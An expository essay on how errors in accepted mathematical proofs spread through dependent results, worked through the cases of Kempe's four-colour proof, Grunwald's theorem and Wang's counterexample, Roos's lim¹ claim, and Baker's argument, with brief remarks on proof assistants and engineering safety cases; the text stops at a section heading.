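# How errors in accepted proofs spread, and what follows for AI-produced mathematics and safety arguments

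## What an accepted proof is and how results depend on one another

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof, or from statements already proved. Once specialists accept a proof, its conclusion becomes a theorem that anyone may use in further proofs, usually without rereading the original argument. This practice lets mathematicians build on earlier work, but it also allows errors to spread. If an accepted proof is wrong, every later result that needs its theorem depends on a statement nobody has proved. The same concern applies to proofs that AI systems write and, outside mathematics, to the long written arguments people rely on that an aircraft or an AI system is safe.

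### Proofs in principle and in print

In principle a proof can leave nothing out. Its author fixes a list of axioms and rules of inference, and every line either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Logicians call this a formal proof. A machine could check it without understanding the subject.

Journals print informal proofs, which *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) describes as a mixture of ordinary language and symbols that leaves many steps implicit. Philosophers call the usual account of how these proofs relate to formal derivations the Standard View. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) sets out a version in which an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. This doesn't settle whether the published proof is any good, because a provable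 statement has a formal derivation either way. A true theorem can therefore have a bad published proof for years.

Mathematicians compress proofs deliberately, because a proof with every step written down would be too long for a reader to take in. They leave routine steps to the specialist, writing "it is easy to see that", and cite earlier theorems instead of proving them again. The number theorist Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, compares the literature to a library in which a reader asks "why?" a reasonable number of times and then relies on what is already on the shelves.

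Sometimes mathematicians have no realistic alternative to relying on a proof they haven't checked. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about area-minimising surfaces ran to 1,728 pages as a preprint. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) recounts that the mathematician Thomas Hales asked how he could become confident enough in the proof to cite it. He thought he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year.

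### What referees check

Before a journal prints a proof, its editor normally asks an expert, the referee, to read it. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, used 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, to study this process. Editors usually ask for only one report, because checking is so slow that a second seems a waste of effort. The interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent fifty hours or more on a single paper.

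Most interviewees did not read line by line when refereeing. A good referee knows where a problem is hard, goes to that page, and studies how the author got past the difficulty. Referees pay less attention to passages that look plausible. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed" the second. Referees also consider the author's record, and nearly all interviewees held the author mainly responsible for correctness.

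Editors disagree about how thoroughly a referee should check proofs. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got only eleven answers on this point, a tiny sample. Six editors wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail, though one of them added that in practice he would be happy with a referee who checked some. The other five were content with some. Readers of a published paper cannot tell how thoroughly its referee checked the proofs.

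A referee does not normally referee the papers that a submission cites. As Geist and colleagues point out, a theorem that uses a published result depends on how well referees checked that result, the results it uses, and so on.

Publication is therefore only a step towards acceptance. An accepted proof is an argument that specialists treat as settled and cite without rechecking. The topologist Skopenkov (2021), in *On different reliability standards in current mathematical research*, describes a related idea, the "reliable reference", which is a text whose results others can use without repeating the author's checks. Many mathematicians want more than a journal's approval before they trust a proof this way. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), they look for several experts who have each checked the proof, since experts with different backgrounds check in different ways.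 The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, requires that a solution be published, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

A proof can be published without being accepted. One example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers, which appeared in 2021 in a refereed journal of which he was chief editor. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix have argued that it is not a proof, and Greiffenhagen found mathematicians divided over it, with many suspending judgement.

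### Gaps, false theorems and misapplied theorems

A gap is a missing or invalid step in a proof whose conclusion may still be true. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described it as "a spot where a miracle happens", meaning that the referee understands everything before and after it, but not how the author got from one to the other. Mathematicians also use the word for harmless omissions, where the author checked the details but left them out for brevity. Readers cannot always tell from the printed proof whether the author checked a step.

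A false theorem, meaning a statement published as proved that has a counterexample, is worse because no repair of the proof can save the statement as it stands. Adrien-Marie Legendre claimed in 1798 that 6 is not the sum of two rational cubes. In 1865 Gabriel Lamé pointed out that 6 = (37/21)³ + (17/21)³, which anyone can check by hand.

It is also possible to reach a wrong conclusion from a correct theorem, by applying it where its hypotheses do not hold. Take two functions *f* and *g* and form the expression *fg′ − f′g*, their Wronskian. If both functions are analytic, meaning that near every point a power series represents them, and the Wronskian is zero everywhere, then one function is a constant multiple of the other. Now try *f* = *x*² and *g* = *x*|*x*|. The derivatives are 2*x* and 2|*x*|, so the Wronskian is 2*x*²|*x*| − 2*x*²|*x*| = 0. Yet the functions are equal for positive *x*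 and opposite in sign for negative *x*, so neither is a constant multiple of the other. The theorem is fine; *x*|*x*| is not analytic. Rereading the theorem's proof would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the paper that uses it. (Leave the condition out of the statement, as Paul Mansion did in an 1887 textbook, and the result is a false theorem.)

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

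The four-colour theorem is the result that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it contained a gap that nobody reported for eleven years.

Kempe showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose we remove such a country, X, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put X back. If X's neighbours have three colours or fewer between them, X can take an unused colour. The rest of the proof deals with the cases where the neighbours have all four.

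Suppose X has four neighbours A, B, C and D, in that order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If the chain of red and green countries containing A does not reach C, swapping red and green throughout it turns A green and frees red for X. If the chain does reach C, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue and yellow chain containing B turns B yellow without changing D, and frees blue for X. This part of the argument is correct.

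With five neighbours, one colour occurs twice. Suppose A to E are red, blue, yellow, green and blue. In the difficult case, a red-yellow chain links A to C and a red-green chain links A to D. To free blue, Kempe made two swaps at once: blue with green in the chain containing B, and blue with yellow in the chain containing E. Either swap is valid alone, but Sipka explains in *Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the two chains can touch. A green country in the first may border a yellow country in the second, and the two swaps then turn both countries blue.

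Readers missed the error in Kempe's paper, including William Story, who read it before publication and made some simplifications, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*. Sipka points to the way Kempe wrote the paper. It is almost all prose, and none of its sixteen simple diagrams shows the full argument on a map of any complexity. A reader who tried only easy maps would have seen the double swap succeed.

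In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which Kempe's method of proving the four-colour theorem fails. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) notes that four colours do suffice for this map, so it was not a counterexample to the theorem itself. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he could not correct it.

Heawood also used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that every map needs at most five colours. With five colours available, the difficult case is a country whose five neighbours all have different colours, and a single swap of the kind Kempe had used for four neighbours resolves it. The four-colour theorem remained unproved until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with heavy use of a computer. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts that colour swaps of Kempe's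 kind were still among their tools.

### Results as a graph

A dependent result is a theorem, program or safety claim whose justification uses an earlier result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees recalled a doctoral student who explained at the blackboard a theorem that could not be true. The student had checked all his own computations and they were correct, but there was a mistake in a published paper he had relied on.

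Nathanson (2008) concludes in *Desperately seeking mathematical truth* that to know a theorem is true, we need its proof and every theorem the proof uses to be correct. We can picture these dependencies as a graph in which each result is a node, with an arrow to every result its proof needs.

Suppose there are six results, A to F. A and B have proofs that use none of the others. The proof of C uses A, the proof of D uses both A and B, and the proof of F uses D. E has two separate proofs, one from C and one from B. The table shows what happens when somebody finds that A is wrong and, as a separate case, that B is wrong.

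| Result | What its proof needs | If A fails | If B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none of the others | fails | stands |
| B | none of the others | stands | fails |
| C | A | loses support | stands |
| D | A and B | loses support | loses support |
| E | C, or else B | stands, through B | stands, through C |
| F | D | loses support | loses support |

F loses its proof in both cases, although its author may never have read A or B. D also loses its proof in both cases, because it needs two results to hold. E keeps a proof if only one of A and B fails, because it has a second route, but not if both fail. A second route helps only if it avoids the faulty result. If E's other proof had gone through D instead of B, an error in A would have invalidated both proofs.

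A result that loses its support may still be true. If A's proof only has a gap, repairing it restores C, D and F with no change to their own proofs. If A is false, someone has to check whether each one can be proved from a weaker, corrected version of A. An error cascade occurs when several results fail because they all depend on one that was wrong.

Mathematicians seldom draw this graph. A reference list is a poor substitute because it does not separate citations for theorems a paper needs from citations for history and motivation.

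### Proof assistants and what they rest on

Some projects that use proof assistants map how their results depend on one another. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating a statement and its proof into that language is called formalisation. The project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, had what its members call a blueprint. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes this as a map of every formalised statement and of how the statements depend on one another. People also combine proof assistants with AI. In early 2026, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a problem of Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years.

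Granville asks who would verify a formal proof. In a proof assistant, the kernel does this. It is the small part of the program that checks whether a proof is valid. The rest of the program helps people write proofs, for instance by searching for missing steps. Bugs in that part can't let a bad proof through as long as everything it produces has to pass the kernel. A bug in the kernel itself could.

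The correctness of a checked result depends on everything in the trusted base: the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, and the hardware. Definitions are easy to overlook. Suppose somebody formalised the four-colour theorem with a definition of "map" that mistakenly allowed at most four countries. The proof would be trivial and the kernel would rightly accept it, but it would not prove the actual four-colour theorem. In the graph, the kernel and the axioms lie beneath every result the program has checked, and each definition lies beneath every result that uses it.

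### Safety cases

Engineers use arguments with a similar structure, called safety cases, to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as test results and inspections, and arguments that the evidence supports the claims.

For a passenger lift in an office building, the top claim is that the lift is acceptably safe for carrying people. Beneath it are narrower claims, for instance that the car will not fall if a cable breaks. The evidence for the cable claim might be a test in which the emergency brake held a fully loaded car. The argument would be that the installed brake is the same model, carries the same load and gets regular maintenance. If the test used a different model, the cable claim loses its support, and so does the top claim, as F did when A failed. A second brake with its own tests would support the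 cable claim separately, unless both brakes depend on the same neglected maintenance.

The steps in a safety case are weaker than those in a proof, however. True premises and valid inferences guarantee a proof's conclusion, but the inferences in a safety case are mostly judgements, so the lift can fail in a way that nobody listed even if every test report is accurate. The stated use and setting limit where a safety case applies, as hypotheses do for a theorem. If a hospital installs the same lift and moves heavy scanners in it, the old case may be right about the office and still not show that the lift is safe in the hospital.

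## Grunwald's theorem: a false result used for fifteen years

In 1933 the German mathematician Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in number theory that was itself false, unlike the four-colour theorem, which turned out to be true even though Kempe's proof failed. George Whaples published a second proof of Grunwald's theorem in 1942, also wrong, and nobody noticed the error until 1948. A theorem about algebras, one of the central results of the period, depended on Grunwald's. It was still true, because its proof needed much less than Grunwald had claimed.

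### Local and global solutions

Modular arithmetic is enough to understand part of Grunwald's claim, which concerns equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a*, where *a* is a whole number. A global solution is a rational number *x* that satisfies the equation. The equation has a local solution at a prime *p* exactly when it has solutions modulo every power of *p*. Number theorists combine these into one solution in a larger number system, the *p*-adic numbers. They also count a real solution as local.

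A global solution gives a local solution at every prime. The converse would be more useful, because finding solutions modulo *p* only requires searching finitely many numbers. It holds for squares. If a whole number is a square modulo all but finitely many primes, it is the square of a whole number. Since 2 is not the square of a whole number, it must be a non-square modulo infinitely many primes, starting with 3, 5, 11 and 13. Number theorists call a result of this kind a local–global principle.

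Zhang (2017) explains in *The Grunwald–Wang Theorem and Isomorphic Radical Extensions* that Grunwald's theorem would extend the principle from squares to all *n*th powers. That extension is false, and the number 16 is a counterexample.

### A missing step in a proof about algebras

Grunwald's theorem came out of the study of algebras, which are number systems where the order of multiplication may matter. William Hamilton's quaternions are the best-known example. They extend the complex numbers with a new element *j*, where *j*² = −1 and *ij* = −*ji*.

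In 1931 Richard Brauer, Helmut Hasse and Emmy Noether proved that all central simple algebras over a number field *K* are cyclic, which means that the same general construction produces them all. A number field extends the rational numbers with roots of a polynomial. One example is the set of all numbers *a* + *b*√7 with *a* and *b* rational. In a central simple algebra over *K*, roughly, only the elements of *K* commute with everything, and the algebra does not break down into simpler ones. Adrian Albert, in the United States, independently contributed to the proof.

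The recipe starts from a cyclic extension *L* of *K*, a larger field whose symmetries over *K* are all repetitions of one symmetry, σ. The number of these symmetries, *n*, is the degree of the extension. We then add an element *u* such that *u*ⁿ lies in *K* and *xu* = *u*σ(*x*) for every *x* in *L*. For example, the result is the quaternions when *K* is the real numbers, *L* is the complex numbers, *u* is *j*, and σ turns *i* into −*i*.

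To prove that an algebra is cyclic, one has to find a suitable *L*. At each prime *p* of *K*, the algebra has a local index *m*ₚ, a number that is 1 for all but finitely many primes. The field *L* must have a certain degree *n*, and its local degree at each *p* (its degree when we replace *K* and *L* by their *p*-adic versions) must be a multiple of *m*ₚ. Hasse's Existence Theorem is the claim that such an *L* always exists.

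Roquette (2004), in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem in historical perspective*, looked for the proof of this step. Hasse had written up the joint paper in about a day, to get it into a birthday volume for his teacher Kurt Hensel. For the Existence Theorem he referred to a footnote in another of his papers, where he only promised a proof elsewhere. In a later paper he cited a forthcoming article by Howard Engstrom, a young American visitor to Göttingen, which Roquette could not find in any journal. Hasse's other reference was to his doctoral student, Grunwald.

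### Grunwald in 1933 and Whaples in 1942

Hasse had noticed that the methods of Grunwald's 1932 thesis could yield the missing proof, and he suggested that Grunwald publish it separately. Grunwald's paper appeared the following year with a much stronger theorem. The Existence Theorem controls only the local degrees of *L*, but Grunwald claimed that one could choose the local fields themselves. Suppose we choose finitely many primes of *K* and any cyclic extension of the *p*-adic field at each, and let *n* be a common multiple of the degrees of these extensions. According to Grunwald, *K* then has a cyclic extension of degree *n* that has exactly the chosen extensions at the chosen primes.

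Roquette locates the mistake in a lemma that Grunwald's 1933 paper cited from his thesis. The lemma concerned a prime number *p*, and Grunwald had not seen that *p* = 2 needed separate treatment. A referee who checked every line of the paper but trusted the thesis would have found nothing wrong.

Grunwald's proof was difficult. It combined methods from analysis with class field theory, the branch of number theory that describes extensions whose symmetries commute. Whaples found a simpler proof that used class field theory but not analysis.

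### Wang's counterexample

In the spring of 1948, Emil Artin's student Bill Mills presented Whaples's proof in Artin's seminar on class field theory at Princeton. John Tate recalled that the students had all heard the proof "without our noticing anything". In a letter to Roquette, Tate wrote that he was in Artin's office some days later when Shianghao Wang, another member of the seminar, came in with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof. Within an hour or two Wang had a counterexample to the theorem, and Artin was astonished.

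The computation with 16 is short. Begin with the factorisation

*x*⁸ − 16 = (*x*⁴ − 4)(*x*⁴ + 4) = (*x*² − 2)(*x*² + 2)(*x*² − 2*x* + 2)(*x*² + 2*x* + 2).

The last two factors come from writing *x*⁴ + 4 as (*x*² + 2)² − (2*x*)². To solve *x*⁸ ≡ 16 modulo an odd prime *p*, it is enough to find an *x* that makes one factor divisible by *p*. If 2 is a square modulo *p*, the factor *x*² − 2 has a root, and if −2 is a square, *x*² + 2 has one. The factor *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, so if −1 is a square, say *b*² ≡ −1, then *x* = 1 + *b* is a root.

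Modulo any odd prime, at least one of −1, 2 and −2 is a square. This is because the product of two non-squares is a square, so if neither −1 nor 2 is a square, their product −2 must be.

| Prime | Which number is a square | Value of *x* | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 ≡ 1² | 1 | 1⁸ = 1 ≡ 16 |
| 5 | −1 ≡ 2² | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3⁸ = 6561 ≡ 1 ≡ 16 |
| 7 | 2 ≡ 3² | 3 | 3⁸ = 6561 ≡ 2 ≡ 16 |
| 11 | −2 ≡ 3² | 3 | 3⁸ = 6561 ≡ 5 ≡ 16 |

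A standard result called Hensel's lemma turns each of these solutions into solutions modulo *p*², *p*³ and so on, so 16 is an eighth power locally at every odd prime. It is also an eighth power in the real numbers, since (√2)⁸ = 16.

But 16 is not the eighth power of a rational number. A rational eighth root of 16 would be a root of one of the four factors. The roots of *x*² − 2 are ±√2, which are irrational, and the other three factors are positive for every real *x*.

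The number 16 is an eighth power locally at every prime except 2. It fails at 2 because no eighth power leaves remainder 16 modulo 32. An odd number has an odd eighth power, and the eighth power of an even number is divisible by 256, so it leaves remainder 0.

Requiring a local solution at every prime, with no exceptions, saves the principle over the rational numbers but not, as Zhang shows, over the field of numbers *a* + *b*√7. In this field 7 is a square, and −7 is a square modulo every power of 2 (for instance, −7 ≡ 5² modulo 32). So −1 = (−7 × 7)/49 is a square locally at 2, and 1 + √−1 is a local eighth root of 16, as before. Therefore 16 is an eighth power locally everywhere, but it has no eighth root in the field itself, which lies inside the real numbers and does not contain √2.

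The number 16 also gives a counterexample to Grunwald's theorem in its original form. With the rationals as *K*, the theorem implies that there is a cyclic extension *L* of degree 8 in which 2 remains prime. The norm of an element of *L* is the product of its images under the eight symmetries, so the norm of a rational number *a* is *a*⁸. Likewise, every local eighth power is a local norm. Since 16 is an eighth power in the reals and locally at every odd prime, it is a local norm in all those places. For a cyclic extension, the product formula of class field theory implies that a number that is a local norm everywhere except perhaps in one place is a local norm there too, so 16 must also be a local norm at 2. But if 2 remains prime in *L*, the power of 2 in every local norm at 2 is a multiple of 8. Since 16 = 2⁴, it is not a local norm at 2, so no such *L* exists.

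### Why the prime 2 is different

Lorenz and Roquette, in *The theorem of Grunwald-Wang in the setting of valuation theory*, trace the failure to the roots of unity, the numbers that have some positive power equal to 1. Suppose we add the eighth roots of unity to the rationals. Each symmetry of the resulting field raises all of these roots to the same power, which can be 1, 3, 5 or 7. Since 3², 5² and 7² are all 1 modulo 8, doing any symmetry twice has no effect. No single symmetry therefore generates all four, which means that the extension is not cyclic.

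This never happens with odd primes. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 9 are 2, 4, 8, 7, 5 and 1, which are all the remainders that share no factor with 9, so the ninth roots of unity give a cyclic extension. The fourth roots of unity do too, so among powers of 2 the problem first appears at 8.

The field of eighth roots of unity also explains the behaviour of 16. A cyclic extension of degree 4 contains only one field of degree 2, but this field contains three, generated by √−1, √2 and √−2, the square roots in Wang's example. Modulo any odd prime, at least one of these square roots exists, though which one varies with the prime, and any one of them gives an eighth root of 16. The rational numbers contain none of them, so 16 has no rational eighth root.

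The exceptions are rare. Zhang derives the full list over the rationals from Artin and Tate's lecture notes on class field theory. A rational number that is an *n*th power at all but finitely many primes is the *n*th power of a rational number, unless *n* is a multiple of 8 and the number has the form 2ⁿᐟ² *b*ⁿ. For *n* = 8, the exceptions are 16 times an eighth power. Even where Grunwald's theorem fails for degree *n*, some cyclic extension of degree 2*n* has the required local behaviour.

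### What the dependent results needed

Wang's discovery put the theorem of Brauer, Hasse and Noether in doubt. According to Zhang, the only published proof of the Existence Theorem deduced it from Grunwald's theorem. Grunwald's theorem can fail only when *n* is a multiple of 8, so the published proof that the algebras are cyclic still worked for most of them, but not for the rest.

However, the Existence Theorem requires only certain local degrees, which makes it much easier to satisfy. Consider again degree 8 at the prime 2. No cyclic extension of the rationals of degree 8 keeps 2 prime, but the field generated by √(2 + √(2 + √2)) is cyclic of degree 8 and also has local degree 8 at 2, because 2 becomes the eighth power of a prime ideal there. Grunwald's theorem would let us exclude this field by prescribing a different local extension, but either kind of local extension is enough to show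 that an algebra is cyclic.

Hasse (1950), in *Zum Existenzsatz von Grunwald in der Klassenkörpertheorie*, proved that the Existence Theorem holds in every case, even where Grunwald's theorem fails, and corrected Grunwald's theorem by stating its exceptions. Wang had independently found a correct version in his doctoral thesis, and the result is now called the Grunwald–Wang theorem. Hanke (2007), in *On absolute Galois splitting fields of central simple algebras*, notes that the weaker theorem, which prescribes only local degrees, has no exceptions.

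Some related results needed even less. Two algebras are similar if they are matrix algebras over the same division algebra, an algebra in which every nonzero element has an inverse. By 1932 Hasse had a fairly elementary proof that every central simple algebra over a number field is similar to a cyclic one. The 1931 work also implied that the index and exponent of such an algebra, two numbers that measure its size, are equal. In 1935 Hasse pointed out to Albert that the proof of this equality works with non-cyclic extensions, which are easy to construct.

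| Result | Extension its proof needs | Effect of the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Local *n*th powers are global *n*th powers | cyclic, with exact local fields | false for some numbers when 8 divides *n* |
| Every central simple algebra is cyclic | cyclic, of fixed degree, with suitable local degrees | lost its published proof for some degrees; proof restored in 1950 |
| Every central simple algebra is similar to a cyclic one | cyclic, of any degree, with suitable local degrees | none |
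| Index equals exponent | any extension with suitable degrees | none |

Hasse had been looking for ways around Grunwald's theorem since the 1930s because he thought its proof too heavy a foundation for such a basic result. He did not doubt the theorem itself. In 1935 he saw that a new theorem of Albert's made Grunwald's unnecessary for division algebras of prime degree. He hoped to extend the method to prime powers, but Albert showed three years later that this would not work. Grunwald's theorem can fail only when the degree is a multiple of 8, so the error did not affect the prime degrees.

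### Why the second proof did not expose the error

Any proof of a false theorem contains an error, so Whaples had a chance to find the problem when he wrote a second proof. But he was trying to simplify the proof of a result that number theorists already accepted. Someone doing that has little reason to ask whether the result holds for *p* = 2, and an argument that treats all primes alike looks more elegant. This is a guess about Whaples's reasoning, but it fits what happened at the seminar, where specialists and good students followed his proof and saw nothing wrong.

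Number theorists had some warning about the prime 2. The Kronecker–Weber theorem states that every extension of the rationals whose symmetries commute lies inside a field generated by roots of unity. Leopold Kronecker announced it in 1853 and admitted having difficulty with extensions whose degree is a power of 2. The mathematician Keith Conrad writes that Heinrich Weber's 1886 proof, the first that others accepted, also had an error at 2, which went unnoticed for about ninety years. David Hilbert gave a correct proof in 1896. Because the theorem was true, Hilbert's proof did not expose Weber's error, and if anything it gave mathematicians less reason to reread Weber.

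Re-proving a theorem is therefore a weak way to find errors in the original proof. A correct new proof of a true theorem can leave the old error unnoticed. If the theorem is false, the new proof may repeat the old mistake and make the theorem look better supported. Grunwald's theorem had two published proofs after 1942, and a reader who counted them as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a false theorem.

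Wang looked for a case in which a lemma failed, and finding one led him to discover that the theorem failed too. He did not need to understand class field theory better than Whaples did. Anyone who had suspected a problem with the prime 2 and tried degrees 2, 4 and 8 over the rationals would have found a counterexample at degree 8.

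## Two false theorems and the papers that used them: Roos and Baker

Mathematicians used Grunwald's false theorem for fifteen years, and two later errors lasted about three times as long. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a false theorem in homological algebra, and a counterexample appeared only in 2001. In 1970 I. N. Baker published a theorem about functions of a complex variable, and in 2016 Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the proof. Baker's theorem may be true, but his argument would also prove a more general statement that is false. Both papers were three pages long, and other mathematicians built on them.

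### Inverse limits and what they lose

Roos's theorem is about inverse limits. Take a sequence of groups A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, with a map from each group to the one before it. An element of the inverse limit is a choice of one element from each group, such that each map sends the element chosen from its group to the element chosen from the previous group.

For example, let the groups be the remainders on division by 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and let each map drop the leading digit, so that 333 goes to 33 and 33 goes to 3. An element of the inverse limit is then a string of digits that runs forever to the left. Every whole number gives such a string (7 gives …0007 and −1 gives …9999), but …3333 doesn't come from any whole number. If *N* left the remainders 3, 33, 333 and so on, then 3*N* + 1 would be divisible by every power of 10 (for instance, 3 × 333 + 1 = 1000). Then 3*N* + 1 would have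 to be 0, which is impossible for a whole number *N*.

So the whole numbers reach every remainder at each stage but not every string in the limit. Algebraists measure this failure with a group called lim¹. Suppose the maps from a sequence B to a sequence C are surjective (they reach every element) at every stage, and let A be the sequence of elements they send to zero. An exact sequence in the Stacks project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, implies that if lim¹ of A is zero, the map from the limit of B to the limit of C is surjective too. In the example, A consists of the multiples of 10, 100, 1000 and so on.

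For groups, lim¹ is zero exactly when a certain list of equations always has a solution. Choose any *a*₀ in A₀, *a*₁ in A₁ and so on, and look for *x*₀ in A₀, *x*₁ in A₁ and so on with

*x*₀ − *x*₁ = *a*₀, *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *a*₁, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = *a*₂, …

where each equation uses the map to bring its second term into the same group as the first. Now let A₀ be the whole numbers, A₁ the multiples of 10, A₂ the multiples of 100 and so on, and choose 3, 30, 300, … on the right. Adding the first three equations gives *x*₀ = 333 + *x*₃, where *x*₃ is a multiple of 1000. Continuing in this way, *x*₀ would have to leave the remainders 3, 33, 333 and so on, which no whole number does. The equations have no solution, so lim¹ is not zero. Mornev, in *The pro-étale cohomology of Z_ℓ*, works out the same example with powers of a prime in place of powers of 10.

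The Mittag-Leffler condition excludes this behaviour by requiring that, for each *n*, the image of A*ₘ* in A*ₙ* stops shrinking once *m* is large enough. The multiples of 10, 100, 1000 and so on fail it because they shrink forever. If every map is surjective, the condition holds and the equations are easy to solve. We can choose *x*₀ freely, then an *x*₁ that maps to *x*₀ − *a*₀, then an *x*₂ that maps to *x*₁ − *a*₁, and continue. Mornev deduces the general case for abelian groups by splitting the sequence into a part with surjective maps and a part in which every element eventually maps to zero.

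### Roos's claim and Neeman's counterexample

Roos made the claim for abelian categories. These are collections of objects and maps in which one can form kernels, images and quotients as with abelian groups, though the objects need not consist of elements. He assumed that products are exact, a condition called AB4*, which implies that a product of surjections is a surjection. He claimed that under this assumption lim¹ is zero for every sequence that satisfies the Mittag-Leffler condition.

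The argument for groups does not carry over, because it chooses elements one after another. Exact products let us solve infinitely many independent problems at once, but here the choice of *x*₁ depends on *x*₀, the choice of *x*₂ depends on *x*₁, and so on.

In 2002, Neeman's *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* outlined an abelian category with exact products where the claim fails. Neeman had published a fuller account in a book the year before. The construction is easiest to follow with every arrow reversed, which turns an abelian category into another abelian category. Surjections become injections, and inverse limits become direct limits. A direct limit joins a sequence A₀ → A₁ → A₂ → … by identifying each element with its image in the next group.

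Let every group in the sequence be the *p*-adic integers, in which high powers of the prime *p* count as small, and let every map be multiplication by *p*. Write [*b*]*ₙ* for the element *b* at stage *n*. The direct limit identifies [*a*]₀ with [*pa*]₁, then with [*p*²*a*]₂, and so on. For ordinary groups, a nonzero *a* never becomes zero along the way. But Neeman built the category from groups whose elements have sizes, and in it an infinite sum is legitimate if its terms shrink to zero. We can therefore add up all the differences

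([*a*]₀ − [*pa*]₁) + ([*pa*]₁ − [*p*²*a*]₂) + ([*p*²*a*]₂ − [*p*³*a*]₃) + …

Each bracket is zero in the direct limit, and everything except [*a*]₀ cancels, so [*a*]₀ is zero. The same argument works at every stage, so the whole direct limit is zero.

The constant sequence of *p*-adic integers, in which every map leaves each element unchanged, has the *p*-adic integers as its direct limit. Multiplication by *pⁿ* at stage *n* embeds this sequence in the collapsing one, but in the limit the embedding becomes a map from a nonzero object to zero, which is not injective. Roos's claim would rule this out, because the quotients of the collapsing sequence by the constant one satisfy the mirror image of the Mittag-Leffler condition. Reversing the arrows again gives the counterexample. Pierre Deligne contributed an appendix with another way to look at it.

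### How Roos's theorem recovered

Neeman wrote that "many people since have known and used" the theorem, and kept the 2002 account short and non-technical so that they could read it. Whether their results still held depended on the categories they worked in. Results that applied the theorem to abelian groups, or to modules over a ring, were unaffected because one can choose elements in those categories.

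Roos published a correction in 2006. It included a theorem, which he had proved with Ofer Gabber, that the claim is true if the category also has direct sums and a generator. The Stacks project defines a generator as an object *U* such that, whenever *N* is a proper part of *M*, some map from *U* to *M* does not land inside *N*. For abelian groups the whole numbers are a generator, because a map from them to *M* can send 1 to any element of *M*, including one outside *N*. Maps from a generator can therefore serve some of the purposes that elements do. Neeman's category has direct sums and exact products, so it cannot have a generator.

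Many categories that algebraists use do have one, including the categories of sheaves that Mornev discusses. Mornev quotes the corrected theorem but doesn't rely on it. There are enough special objects on which evaluating these sheaves preserves exactness, so the problem reduces to abelian groups.

Other work includes the extra hypothesis in its own theorems. In *Homotopy limits of complexes*, Alonso Tarrío, Alvite Pazó and Jeremías López (2026) use the Roos–Gabber result to prove that certain subcategories are closed under a construction called the homotopy limit. They assume direct sums, exact products and a generator. If they had relied on the 1961 version, they could have left out the generator, and their proof would then have had a gap.

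### Baker's argument

Baker studied entire functions (those differentiable at every point of the complex plane) that are not polynomials, such as *e*ᶻ. A region is completely invariant under such a function *f* if it is exactly the set of points that *f* sends into it. Baker's theorem states that *f* cannot have two disjoint completely invariant regions. It matters to people who study the effects of applying *f* repeatedly.

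Baker's proof never uses the repeated application of *f*. If it were correct, it would show that for any two disjoint regions without holes, G₁ and G₂, at least one has a disconnected preimage. (The preimage of a region is the set of all points that *f* sends into it.)

This is true for *e*ᶻ. The preimage of a disc around 0 is a half-plane, which is connected. But the preimage of a region without holes that avoids 0 consists of infinitely many separate copies of the region, spaced 2π*i* apart, because each point has infinitely many logarithms. Two disjoint regions cannot both contain 0, so at least one of them has a disconnected preimage.

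For the general case Baker assumed that both preimages are connected and looked for a contradiction.

1. Choose a point *z*₁ in G₁ that has two preimages, *p*₁ and *q*₁.
2. A standard theorem provides a line segment from *z*₁ to a point *z*₂ in G₂ that one can trace back through *f* from either preimage. This gives one curve from *p*₁ to a preimage *p*₂ of *z*₂, and another from *q*₁ to a different preimage *q*₂.
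3. Since the preimage of G₁ is connected, join *p*₁ to *q*₁ inside it. Join *p*₂ to *q*₂ inside the preimage of G₂ in the same way.
4. After some trimming, the four curves enclose a bounded area D. The function *f* sends the edge of D into a figure made of the line segment, a loop in G₁ that starts and ends at *z*₁, and a loop in G₂ that starts and ends at *z*₂.

Baker pictured this figure as a segment with a small loop at each end. In this picture, a path can run from a point just beside the middle of the segment to infinity without crossing the figure. The image of D contains such points, and its boundary lies in the figure, so the image would have to be unbounded. But D is bounded, so its image is bounded, which is a contradiction.

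Duval noticed that the loops need not be small. G₂ can be a long, winding region without holes that curls round *z*₁ and crosses the segment again. A loop that follows the curl can enclose a bounded area together with part of the segment. The image of D can then be this area, so there is no contradiction. The argument works in the picture a reader is likely to draw, as Kempe's did in simple diagrams.

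### Why nobody can repair it by topology alone

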